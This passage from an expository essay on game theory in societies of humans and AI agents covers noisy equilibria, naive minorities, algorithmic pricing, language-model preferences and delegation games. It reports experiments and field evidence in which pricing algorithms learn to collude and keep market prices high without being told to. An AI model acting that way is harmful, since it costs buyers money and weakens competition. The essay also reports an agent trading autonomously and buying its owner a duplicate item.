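This light gives each driver an average of 0, no better than the mixed equilibrium. A better light shows red to both drivers half the time and green to just one of them, chosen at random, the other half. A driver who sees red thinks there is a two in three chance that the other has red too, which makes stopping exactly as good as going. Each driver averages 0.5, still without crashes, but only if neither can see the other's light.

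The simple light determines which equilibrium the players reach, as a convention might, but the noisy human still makes mistakes. She stops at red 88% of the time and goes at green 73% of the time. Even so, the AI does best by obeying the light, and the two crash about 6% of the time.

In *Quantal Correlated Equilibrium in Normal Form Games*, Černý, An and Zhang (2022) model players who receive signals and respond to them with noise. As the noise disappears, the resulting equilibrium approaches an ordinary correlated equilibrium.

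### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, combine noise and correlation in another way, with the aim of predicting play between humans and AIs. They start from the obedience constraints of correlated equilibrium and loosen them. For each player, each recommended action a and each alternative a′, they require

Σ ρ(a, others) × [u(a′, others) − u(a, others)] ≤ γ

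The sum is over all combinations of the other players' actions, ρ is the probability of each combination of all players' actions, and u is the player's payoff. The left side is the gain from switching to a′ whenever the recommendation is a, weighted by how often a is recommended. When γ = 0, the condition defines correlated equilibrium. A positive γ, called slack, allows some disobedience, and in the main version each action of each player has its own slack.

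Many patterns of play usually satisfy these constraints. To get a single prediction, Zhao and colleagues choose the pattern with maximum entropy, −Σ ρ log ρ, which is the most evenly spread one the constraints allow. At least one pattern always satisfies the constraints, because any Nash equilibrium does, and entropy has a single peak on the set of permitted patterns, so there is always exactly one maximum-entropy pattern.

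In our game of chicken with no slack, this rule predicts that both drivers swerve 26% of the time, each driver swerves alone 30% of the time, and they crash 15% of the time. A traffic light satisfies the same constraints with no crashes, and even the mixed equilibrium has fewer crashes than this rule predicts. The rule gives a single prediction by assuming as little as possible about the players, but it gives no reason why they would play that way.

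### How well it fits

For human play, Zhao and colleagues used published records of twelve two-player games with two actions each. The records came from experiments by Selten and Chmura in which 108 groups of eight people each played 200 rounds. For AI play, they collected 201,600 single decisions in the same games from six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5. They crossed the six models and the human population with one another in every game, which gave 588 distributions of joint play. They fitted both models to each distribution and measured the misfit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit.

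| Players | Distributions | Mean misfit, correlated quantal response | Mean misfit, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| Two AIs | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Human and AI | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The new model more than halves the misfit for human pairs, but it also has more free parameters. When each player has two actions, it uses four slacks to match a distribution with only three free numbers, while the logit model uses a single parameter, β. Zhao and colleagues also score each model on the same data they fitted it to, so the results don't show how well either would predict new play. A version with one slack for the whole game has as many parameters as the logit model, and its mean misfit on human pairs is 0.0072. That is still lower than the logit model's, but this version fits better in only six games, worse in five and equally well in one.

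For AI pairs the improvement is only 3%, and both models fit far worse than they do for humans. There is also little apparent reason for the AI decisions to be correlated. Each was a separate request with no history and no common signal, and some of the pairs consist of decisions collected independently. The AIs had nothing to coordinate on except the way the prompts presented the options. The small improvement may therefore come from the extra slacks rather than from correlation.

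In seven games with three to seven actions per player, the new model fitted better in 111 of 147 AI pairings and the logit model in 24. The logit model did best in some games where GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini played each other. In one of these games, they chose the only pure Nash equilibrium 98% to 99% of the time. The new model has trouble fitting such consistent play because it spreads its predictions as evenly as it can.

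The human–AI row matters most for a mixed society, and the older model does better there. But no human played an AI. Zhao and colleagues multiplied how often humans chose each action in one set of records by how often an AI did in another. This makes the two sides' choices independent by construction, as the logit model assumes. It also leaves out any change in people's behaviour when they know they are facing a machine.

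## When a less rational minority changes the result for everyone

One erratic driver can change the outcome of a game of chicken, but most outcomes in a society depend on many people at once. If most of them choose sensibly, the mistakes of the rest might have no noticeable effect on the overall result, or they might spread.

Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, studied populations that contain both sophisticated agents, who correctly foresee what everyone will do, and naive agents, who don't. Which group matters more depends on whether actions are strategic complements, meaning that people want to do more of something when others do more of it, or strategic substitutes, meaning that they want to do less. Their *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989) found that naive agents have a disproportionate effect when actions are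 complements, and sophisticated agents do when actions are substitutes.

In a 2006 survey in *Science*, the economists Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr applied the same reasoning to selfishness. A selfish minority can end cooperation in a group if its behaviour gives the cooperative majority a reason to act selfishly too.

### How far a mistake spreads

Hotel prices are complements, because a hotel can raise its own price without losing many guests when other hotels in town charge more. Driving on congested roads is a substitute, because the train becomes more attractive as more people drive.

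Suppose each sophisticated player's best choice is c + b × the average choice, where b is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. If everyone were sophisticated, they would all choose c/(1 − b), which is the equilibrium. Now let a fraction n of the players be naive and depart from the equilibrium by d. If the average departs by a, the sophisticated players depart by b × a, so

a = n × d + (1 − n) × b × a,

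which gives

a = d × n / (1 − (1 − n)b).

With 20% naive players, the departures, as a share of the naive players' own, are:

| | b = 0.8 | b = 0 | b = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average choice | 56% | 20% | 12% |
| Sophisticated players | 44% | 0% | −10% |

Suppose the equilibrium price of a hotel room is $100 and the naive hotels charge $110. The sophisticated hotels know this and charge about $104.40, because at $100 they would be charging less than they need to. Each increase gives the other sophisticated hotels a reason to raise their prices further, and the average ends up at about $105.60. If naive drivers make 110 trips a year instead of 100, however, the sophisticated drivers cut back to 99, and the average is only about 101.

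The two effects aren't equally strong. As b approaches 1, the average moves almost as far as the naive players do, however few of them there are. But even at b = −1, the sophisticated players offset less than half of the mistake's effect.

The formula uses the naive players' average departure, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If a thousand people misjudge a price independently, the average may hardly move, but it will move a lot if the naive players are a thousand copies of one pricing program that all make the same mistake. The naive minority that matters most in a mixed society could therefore be made up of AIs.

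### An experiment with falling prices

In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Fehr and Tyran (2007) tested the theory on 76 students in Zurich. Groups of four played a pricing game for 30 periods. In each period, every player chose a price from 1 to 30 and predicted the average price of the other three.

The game had two versions with the same equilibrium. Over most of the range, each one-unit rise in the other players' average price raised a player's best price by one unit in the first version and lowered it by one unit in the second. A prediction error of a given size reduced a player's payoff equally in both.

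After period 15, Fehr and Tyran halved the game's money supply, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. Every player received new payoff tables and knew that the others had too, so rational players would have moved to the new prices at once. But the players were used to prices near 25. The tables also gave payoffs in money, and players had to divide these by the others' average price to find their real earnings. This made high prices look better than they were.

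| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period after the change | 6.6 above equilibrium | 1.17 below |
| Average prediction in that period | 8.0 above equilibrium | 0.9 above |
| Exact equilibrium choices in the first two periods | 23% | 67% |
| Periods in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

In both versions, players mostly chose the best price given what they predicted, so the difference came from their predictions. When other groups received tables that showed real payoffs, prices in the complements version were off for only four periods. In the substitutes version, the type of table hardly mattered.

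Fehr and Tyran also simulated the game with fixed player types, where a naive player expects the previous period's average to continue. Four naive players settle in period 27 with either substitutes or complements. If one of the four is rational instead, the group can settle in period 18 with substitutes but only in period 26 with complements.

But the real groups didn't fit a single mix of types. The results with substitutes looked like those of groups with one naive player, while the results with complements looked as if everyone was naive after the first period. Fehr and Tyran conclude that the game itself affects how rational people are. By their measure, 49% of players had rational expectations in the substitutes version and only 26% in the complements version.

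The likely reason is that mistakes are harder to notice with complements. With complements, if three of the four players expect the old prices to continue, they all keep their prices high and their predictions nearly come true. In one such group, a naive player's prediction is wrong by 2 with complements and by 17 with substitutes. People are more likely to notice an error of 17, and they also lose more by it. The share of naive players is therefore likely to be largest in the games where each of them does the most damage.

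### Algorithms among the sellers

Fehr and Tyran designed their game so that nobody could gain from collusion. In pilot experiments without that feature, players tried to collude to keep prices high, and prices adjusted much more slowly. Real sellers can often gain from collusion, and pricing software may learn to collude without anyone telling it to.

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) put people and pricing algorithms in the same laboratory market. In each round, 60 simulated customers bought from the cheapest of two or three sellers if the price was at most 4. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive price was 1, and sellers as a group earned most at 4. After each round there was a 95% chance of another.

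The algorithms used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. They trained against each other in simulations, and Werner chose one that was profitable and hard to exploit. It no longer learned once it faced people. With rare exceptions, it charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charged 1.

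| Sellers | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two humans | 2.48 |
| One human, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three humans | 1.86 |
| Two humans, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One human, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one human with an algorithm did not significantly change the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the maximum. With three sellers, a single algorithm seems to have lowered the price, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.07).

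The algorithm's rule helps to explain these results. If a human and an algorithm both charge 4, the human earns 120 a round. She can earn 180 once by charging 3, but then the algorithm drops to 1, and she has to charge 1 as well, earning 30, before it returns to 4. Her average over the two rounds is 105, so she does better by staying at 4. Against two algorithms, staying at 4 earns her only 80 a round, while alternating between 3 and 1 earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100. By this calculation, which is not Werner's, a human does better by undercutting when she faces two algorithms that follow the rule, but not when she faces one.

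The participants didn't know the rule, and with one algorithm the average price was far below 4. Customers bought from the cheapest seller, so one low price was enough to bring down the price for the whole market. The formula for averages therefore doesn't apply here, and a single human who undercuts the others can protect all the buyers.

The algorithms' advantage over three human sellers also disappeared with practice. The humans' average price rose from 1.57 in their first game to 2.40 in their third, when it no longer differed significantly from the average price of three algorithms.

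One algorithm among three sellers can raise prices as well as lower them. Normann and Sternberg used a version of tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies what the opponent did last, and found that prices were significantly higher than among three humans. The firm that used the algorithm earned less than its rivals, so it had little reason to keep it, even though the algorithm helped the other sellers. Whether participants knew that an algorithm was present made no significant difference to collusion.

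Learning algorithms are not always better than people at cooperating. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that Q-learning algorithms tended to cooperate less than humans, particularly when cooperation was risky.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread.

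Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, the gap between price and cost. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions made at company headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

According to a 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues, adopting the software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, so it more likely raised them by weakening competition.

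The same pattern appeared in Werner's markets with two sellers, where the price rose only when the last human was replaced. The evidence here is indirect, though, because the software is proprietary and outsiders could not see what rules it followed. If the pattern is general, a regulator watching prices as adoption spreads may see little change until the last competitor in a local market adopts the software.

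### When the two groups aren't fixed

The formula assumes that sophisticated players know how many naive players there are. Suppose that 20% are naive but the sophisticated players believe in a different share, and choose what would be best if they were right. The average then departs from equilibrium by the following share of the naive players' departure:

| Share they believe is naive | b = 0.8 | b = −0.8 |
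|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% (correct) | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 73% | −3% |

With complements, overestimating others' rationality keeps the less rational players' mistake from spreading, although the players who overestimate it would earn more if they knew the truth. With substitutes, overestimating it leaves the mistake uncorrected, while underestimating it can push the average slightly past the equilibrium. In the beauty contest, people expected language models to play rationally. If the models they meet turn out to be naive, those people are an example of the first case, overestimating others' rationality in a game with complements.

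Berman and Heller (2020), in *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, model firms that choose how sophisticated their data analysis is and then set the prices or advertising it recommends. The firms end up underestimating how strongly customers react to prices, so they charge too much. This makes them more profitable than in the Nash equilibrium when their choices are strategic complements, because each firm's mistake leads its rivals to charge more, but less profitable when their choices are strategic substitutes. A company may therefore lose money by switching to a better pricing agent, and some firms may use naive analysis because it is more profitable.

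People may also copy the AIs. Suppose the sophisticated players are AIs and half of the naive humans start to imitate them, so the naive share falls from 20% to 10%. With b = −0.8, the average departure falls by about half, from 12% to 6%. With b = 0.8, it falls by only about a third, from 56% to 36%, because the AIs still follow the remaining naive humans.

In a laboratory experiment in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025), human sellers received price recommendations from algorithms designed to recommend collusive strategies, and they took this advice into account when setting their prices. Copying an AI brings a market closer to the competitive equilibrium only if the AI is aiming for that equilibrium.

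A less rational minority can even help. Han and colleagues describe an experiment in which a few bots that behaved partly at random made it easier for people in a network to coordinate. They also point out that AI systems train on data about human behaviour and then affect the behaviour that goes into later data. An AI that learns from people's past choices may pick up their mistakes. On a congested road, some drivers who could have offset those mistakes would then add to them.

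## AI agents as players in their own right

Tang and Xu leave open what an independent agent's payoffs are. A game-theoretic model of a mixed society has to specify them, because best responses and equilibria are defined in terms of payoffs. They could be based on the objective the agent was trained on, the goal its operator gave it, or the preferences its choices reveal. An AI may also have no payoff function at all.

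### Training and instructions

The natural payoff for a pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error is the profit that its training rewards. But once training ended, Werner's algorithm followed the same rule regardless of what it earned.

It is hard even to say what a language model's objective is. Developers first train it to predict text and then adjust it using several kinds of feedback. Once it is in use, nothing rewards or penalises most of what it does. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing a reward model, which scores answers during training, with the language model's own values. Models with broadly similar training have also played the same game in opposite ways.

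The operator's goal is more promising. An agent may still have its owner's instructions even after she has died. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested how closely such instructions match behaviour. They wrote prompts for 24 sets of priorities that gave different weights to money, the partner's share of it, inequality and the environment. Three open-weight models then played a public goods game and two other social dilemmas against scripted partners. Abels and colleagues inferred the payoff function that best explained the models' choices, allowing for random errors and short-sighted planning.

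The models followed the broad priorities in their prompts but mostly missed finer distinctions. On a scale from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1 (strong concern for the partner), prompts aimed at 0 and 1 produced averages of 0.05 and 0.93. But prompts meant to give money a third of the total weight produced a weight of 0.47, and prompts meant to give it half produced 0.48. The effect of an instruction also depended on the game. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

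An operator's goal is therefore a good guide to what an agent will favour, but it may not be precise enough for a game like the prisoner's dilemma between friends, where a small change in the weight on guilt can determine whether the agent cooperates or defects.

### Preferences revealed by choices

Economists would usually infer an agent's payoffs from what it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers then fitted a utility function with noise, in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). A model chooses x over y with probability

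P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% when the two averages are equal and 84% when their difference equals the denominator.

This utility function fitted larger models better. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The fitted function implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

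Forced choices can make a model look more decisive than it is. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these answers 48% to 100% of the time.

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences survive small changes to the outcomes. If a model prefers saving a forest to some other outcome, it should still prefer saving a larger forest. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose the ladder outcome at least as often at each higher step. On average, the 16 model configurations met this standard in only 59.5% of cases, although they ranked two steps of the same ladder correctly 97% of the time.

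This test is strict, since a fall from 50% to 48% at a single step counts as a failure. Choices mostly moved in the right direction, and the step helped predict new choices. But the results count against the claim that coherence grows with scale, because GPT-5.4 Mini kept the order more often than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

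Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model contains several consistent preference rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. No single ranking fits GPT-OSS 20B's choices in dilemmas about a runaway car. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven open-weight models, inconsistencies remained even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

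Their statistical test is less decisive than they claim. It assumes equal noise for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. Such differences can produce some of the same irregularities, though not an outright cycle like GPT-OSS's. The several rankings also don't necessarily represent values. About four were needed to explain DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a question with a right answer.

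People are inconsistent too, as the coffee mug example showed. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) suggests asking whether a model departs from a single utility function more than the people it stands in for do.

For game theory, it matters more whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models and predicted 94% of new choices correctly. They then gave the models competitive writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. When a model ranked that outcome highly, blind judges preferred its work 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models had room to improve, because judges preferred their work 77% of the time when the models were directly urged to do well.

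Abels and colleagues found a similar gap. Without instructions about priorities, the models valued a partner's money about as much as their own in standard choice tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. The partners were scripted and the prompts disclosed their rules, which may have made the models less generous. However, a payoff function fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, often as well as knowing the model's instructions did. The best source for an independent agent's payoffs is therefore its play in similar games, and its choices in a questionnaire are a poor substitute.

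### An agent without payoffs

Some people regard a language model as a text generator that can play any number of characters and has no values of its own. A game can still include such an agent if the modeller writes down what it does in each situation and gives payoffs only to the other players, who best-respond to its rule. A person facing Werner's algorithm, for example, needed to know only its rule.

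If we model an agent as a fixed rule, we can't predict how it would react to a fine or reward it has never faced, so the model is of limited use to anyone designing rules. We also can't say whether an outcome is good or bad for the agent.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) offers a middle position. It defines an agent as having a stake in something if the agent changes its behaviour when that thing is affected or threatened. This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent has feelings or motives. The paper distinguishes stakes that a prompt gives an agent from stakes it inherits from training, and points out that experiments which write the stakes into the prompt can't reveal the inherited ones.

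By this definition, Zhou and Ackerman's models had no detectable stake in the outcomes they ranked highly, but they may have had a stake in avoiding harm. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred their work to work written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. A game-theoretic model of these agents might therefore need little more than a few strong aversions.

### What counts as one player?

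A company's thousands of agents share one interest, so they are one player for most purposes, as in the public goods game above. Copies of a model that work for different people, or for nobody, are harder to classify because they have separate payoffs but may make similar decisions without communicating.

Suppose two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each for its own payoff, and are guaranteed to make the same choice. Then they either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each.

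Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players who know they reason identically should cooperate, and called this superrationality. Whatever one copy picks, the other will pick too, so the only comparison is between 3 and 1. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world, gives the same advice. It doesn't require certainty. If the copies match with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r on average and defecting is worth

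r + 4 × (1 − r) = 4 − 3r,

so cooperating is better whenever r is above two thirds.

Causal decision theorists reply that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Whether the other copy cooperates or defects, defecting earns 1 more. The philosopher David Lewis, who took this side, argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put money in boxes according to what it expects you to take. Cooperating copies end up richer, but on this view that is because the situation rewards irrational players.

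The two sides disagree about whether a copy may treat the other's choice as fixed while it makes its own. Those who favour cooperation object that the payoff of 4 for defecting alone belongs to an outcome that can't occur. Defenders of defection answer that this copy would still get 4 if it acted differently, and that the same is true of any predictable person. Equilibrium theory supports their view, since mutual cooperation isn't even a correlated equilibrium, because each copy would gain by deviating.

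The dispute matters only when the copies decide for themselves and have separate payoffs. If somebody chooses the program for both copies in advance, that person controls both choices, and even a causal decision theorist would write a program that cooperates. If one company collects both payoffs, each act of cooperation adds 2 to the company's total whatever the other copy does, so both sides of the dispute would recommend it.

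Real copies may choose differently because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Thinking alike also doesn't always help them. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. This did not require superrationality, because GPT-4 started by cooperating and stopped only after a defection. In the battle of the sexes, two players who both insist on their own favourite never match, and the two copies matched in only 60% of rounds.

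An agent's behavior may also change between rounds if its underlying model is upgraded. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, while GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6% of the time. Someone whose partner was upgraded from one to the other would face a much less cooperative player, even if the agent kept the same name.

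A small calculation shows how much this matters. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 60% chance of another round, and suppose a person faces an agent that plays trigger. Before each new round, there is a probability h that its developer replaces it with a version that always defects. The value of cooperating, V, is then

V = 3 + 0.6 × [(1 − h) × V + h × 1.5].

The 1.5 is her expected total payoff once she meets the new version, with nothing in the first round and 1 in each round after that. Defecting immediately is worth 5.5, so she should cooperate only if h is below one third.

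She could hold the company responsible instead of the agent. A replacement agent would then inherit its predecessor's record. An independent agent has no company to hold responsible, so she would have to judge whether an edited agent is still the one she knew.

### Are AI agents the rational players?

Researchers who test how rationally AIs play mostly assume that a model's payoffs are the points in the game.

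Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play 1,224 two-player games, each with two options per player and ten rounds. GPT-4 did best, scoring 85% of what it could have scored if both players had acted entirely in its favour. It was unforgiving in the prisoner's dilemma. When an opponent defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. This gave it 90 points in those rounds, more than the 72 it would have received by returning to cooperation.

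GPT-4's play in the battle of the sexes was harder to defend. Many people solve this game by taking turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against an opponent that alternated. It earned nothing in half the rounds, although giving way would have earned it 7 points each time. GPT-4 could predict the opponent's moves correctly from round 5, but it began to alternate only when the researchers asked it to make that prediction before choosing. In an experiment with 195 people, participants coordinated more often and scored higher with the version that predicted first.

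Those models date from 2023. Affonso tested 25 newer ones, up to early 2026, on 38 games. They had become fairly similar at coordination, with success rates from 62% to 85%, and at reasoning about what others will do. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

The two extremes aren't strictly comparable, because Opus played only against fixed strategies and GPT-5 Nano also played against other models, including some that rarely cooperated. But the two still differed widely after an opponent had cooperated, when Opus cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

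The last round shows why it is hard to call either model more rational. All players knew that there would be ten rounds and that nobody could punish a defection in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and never in the last. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, where people usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. If only points count, Opus was making a mistake. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it doesn't reason backwards from the end. As with the loyal friend in the prisoner's dilemma, whether Opus acted rationally depends on its payoff function.

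Either way, giving every AI a δ of 1 and treating the points as its true payoff is a poor description, because it fits GPT-5 Nano in the prisoner's dilemma but not Opus. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models can even reproduce people's aggregate behaviour in game experiments.

Foster's tests of matching pennies showed that more recent models still make mistakes a rational player wouldn't. In their October 2026 study, Abels and colleagues predicted a model's choices better with a planner that made errors and sometimes looked only one round ahead than with a perfect planner that had the model's best-fitting preferences.

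GLEE, a framework by Shapira and colleagues, lets language models and people bargain over a sum, negotiate a sale or try to persuade each other, in free conversation or structured messages. Tennenholtz and Madmon report that no model did best against every opponent. People's results were more extreme than the models'. Depending on the situation and their role, people either beat all the models or did significantly worse. The amount of information the players had and the number of rounds also strongly affected the results.

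In the sales negotiations, Shapira and colleagues measured efficiency by whether the item sold when the buyer valued it more than the seller did, and stayed unsold otherwise. They measured fairness by how close the price was to the midpoint between the two values. Sometimes the best results came from giving the two sides different models. A seller choosing a model therefore needs to know which one the buyer is using, and vice versa.

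GLEE tested the models of its time, but Affonso's later tests also suggest that skill in one kind of game is a poor predictor of skill in another. Models that cooperated readily in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand systematically less when dividing a sum, so the same agent may be both a reliable partner and a firm negotiator.

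## AI agents as assistants: the game between their users

When someone sends an assistant to negotiate for her, the assistant makes the moves that determine her outcome. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this as a delegation game, which separates the payoffs each agent tries to maximise from the payoffs each principal receives. In the paper's version, each principal has one agent and makes no moves herself.

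Keeping the two sets apart lets the model describe an assistant that pursues the wrong goal. But even assistants that do exactly what their principals want can leave all the principals worse off than necessary.

### Four sources of failure

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish four sources of failure and measure each on a scale from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (none):

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. It is 1 if they have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones.
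- **Individual capability** is how well an agent pursues its own payoffs, given what the others do. An agent that gets 90% of the way from its worst available payoff to its best scores 0.9.
- **Collective alignment** is how closely each agent's payoffs match the welfare of the group. It is 1 if all the agents want the same thing.
- **Collective capability** is how well the agents work together despite wanting different things. If none of them makes individual mistakes, it is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best average payoff that they manage to close.

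In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 and the beachfront 2, but if both cars take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront.

| | Autobahn | Beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each car's payoffs are the same as its passenger's. The autobahn is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took different routes, the passengers would get 4 on average. Each car serves its passenger perfectly, so individual alignment and capability are both 1, but collective capability is 0.

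Cars that took turns over many trips would average 4 each. On a single trip, the car on the autobahn could pay the other one 2, which also leaves both passengers with 4. Coordination cannot give both passengers 6, because only one of them can have the autobahn to themselves. The remaining gap between 4 and 6 comes from collective misalignment.

Losses can be much larger than in this example. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games with a single equilibrium, principals lose almost the whole range between the best and worst possible results, even though their agents are perfectly controlled. In their simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute this to the ease of coordinating in small games, so it may not hold for a whole society.

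Even agents that coordinate perfectly may not produce the best total for their principals. Suppose the two cars always choose the outcome with the highest total payoff, but one of them doubles all its payoffs. The total is then 14 when that car gets the autobahn and 10 when the other does, so the same passenger gets the autobahn every time. Doubling a player's payoffs doesn't change their preferences, so the car is still perfectly aligned with its passenger. If the passengers supply the numbers, each has a reason to exaggerate.

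### Misinforming your own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies what people would tell their agents. The paper calls the resulting game the "meta-game", but "user game" is clearer because the players are the users. A user's strategy is what she tells her agent, and her payoff is what she actually gets after the agents play.

The users' agents play the same game many times and learn by regret minimisation. In the long run, each agent does about as well as if it had always played the single action that was best against what the others played. Each agent optimises for the payoffs its user declared, which may differ from her true payoffs.

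In their market example, two firms make the same product. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit really costs 1/2 to make. If a firm declares a cost of x and its rival produces q′, the firm's agent maximises q × (1 − q − q′ − x), so it produces

q = (1 − x − q′)/2.

If both firms declare their true cost, each produces 1/6. The price is 2/3, so each earns 1/6 on every unit and 1/36 in total.

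Now suppose one firm declares a cost of 3/8. Its agent produces 1/4, and the rival's agent cuts back to 1/8. The price falls to 5/8, but the firm sells enough to earn 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, more than 1/36. The honest firm's profit falls to 1/64.

The other firm can do the same. In the equilibrium of the user game, both declare a cost of 2/5 and produce 1/5. The price is 3/5, so each firm earns 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/50, less than if both had been honest. With only the true cost and 2/5 to choose from, the profits in 900ths are:

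| | Declares 1/2 (true) | Declares 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declares 1/2 (true) | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| Declares 2/5 | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the firms, although their customers benefit from the lower price.

The incentive exists because the agents have no strategic foresight, which Kolumbus and Nisan describe as lacking a "theory of mind". A regret-minimising agent responds to what its rival has done and never raises output to make its rival cut back. The user can foresee that the rival will cut back, and reporting a false cost makes her agent act as if it had foreseen this too. This is much like committing to go straight in the game of chicken. Economists found a similar effect in the 1980s when they studied how owners' contracts with managers affect competition between firms.

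Misreporting doesn't always hurt the users. In some games where one player has a dominant strategy (a strategy that is best whatever the other player does), both users end up better off than if they had been honest. In games like matching pennies, users usually have a reason to misreport, but in equilibrium they get exactly what they would have got by reporting honestly.

Delegating to AI agents can also undermine rules that work well for people. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so people bidding for themselves do best to bid what the item is worth to them. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan show that this auction gives users of learning agents a reason to misreport that value to their agents. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, users prefer to tell their agents the truth. An organiser who chose a second-price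 auction to encourage honesty would therefore have to reconsider if the bidders were agents.

### Does this apply to language models?

The theorems apply to agents that reach an equilibrium of the declared game, which language models often don't. In the experiments by Abels and colleagues, the models followed broad priorities but missed finer distinctions, so they might act much the same whether a cost is 1/2 or 2/5.

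A language model may also have the foresight that a regret minimiser lacks. If it can predict that producing more will make a learning rival cut back, its user can tell it the true cost. This removes one reason to misreport, but there may be others. For example, a seller might hide her lowest acceptable price from her agent in case it reveals the figure to a buyer.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then traded on Slack without consulting anyone, and one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

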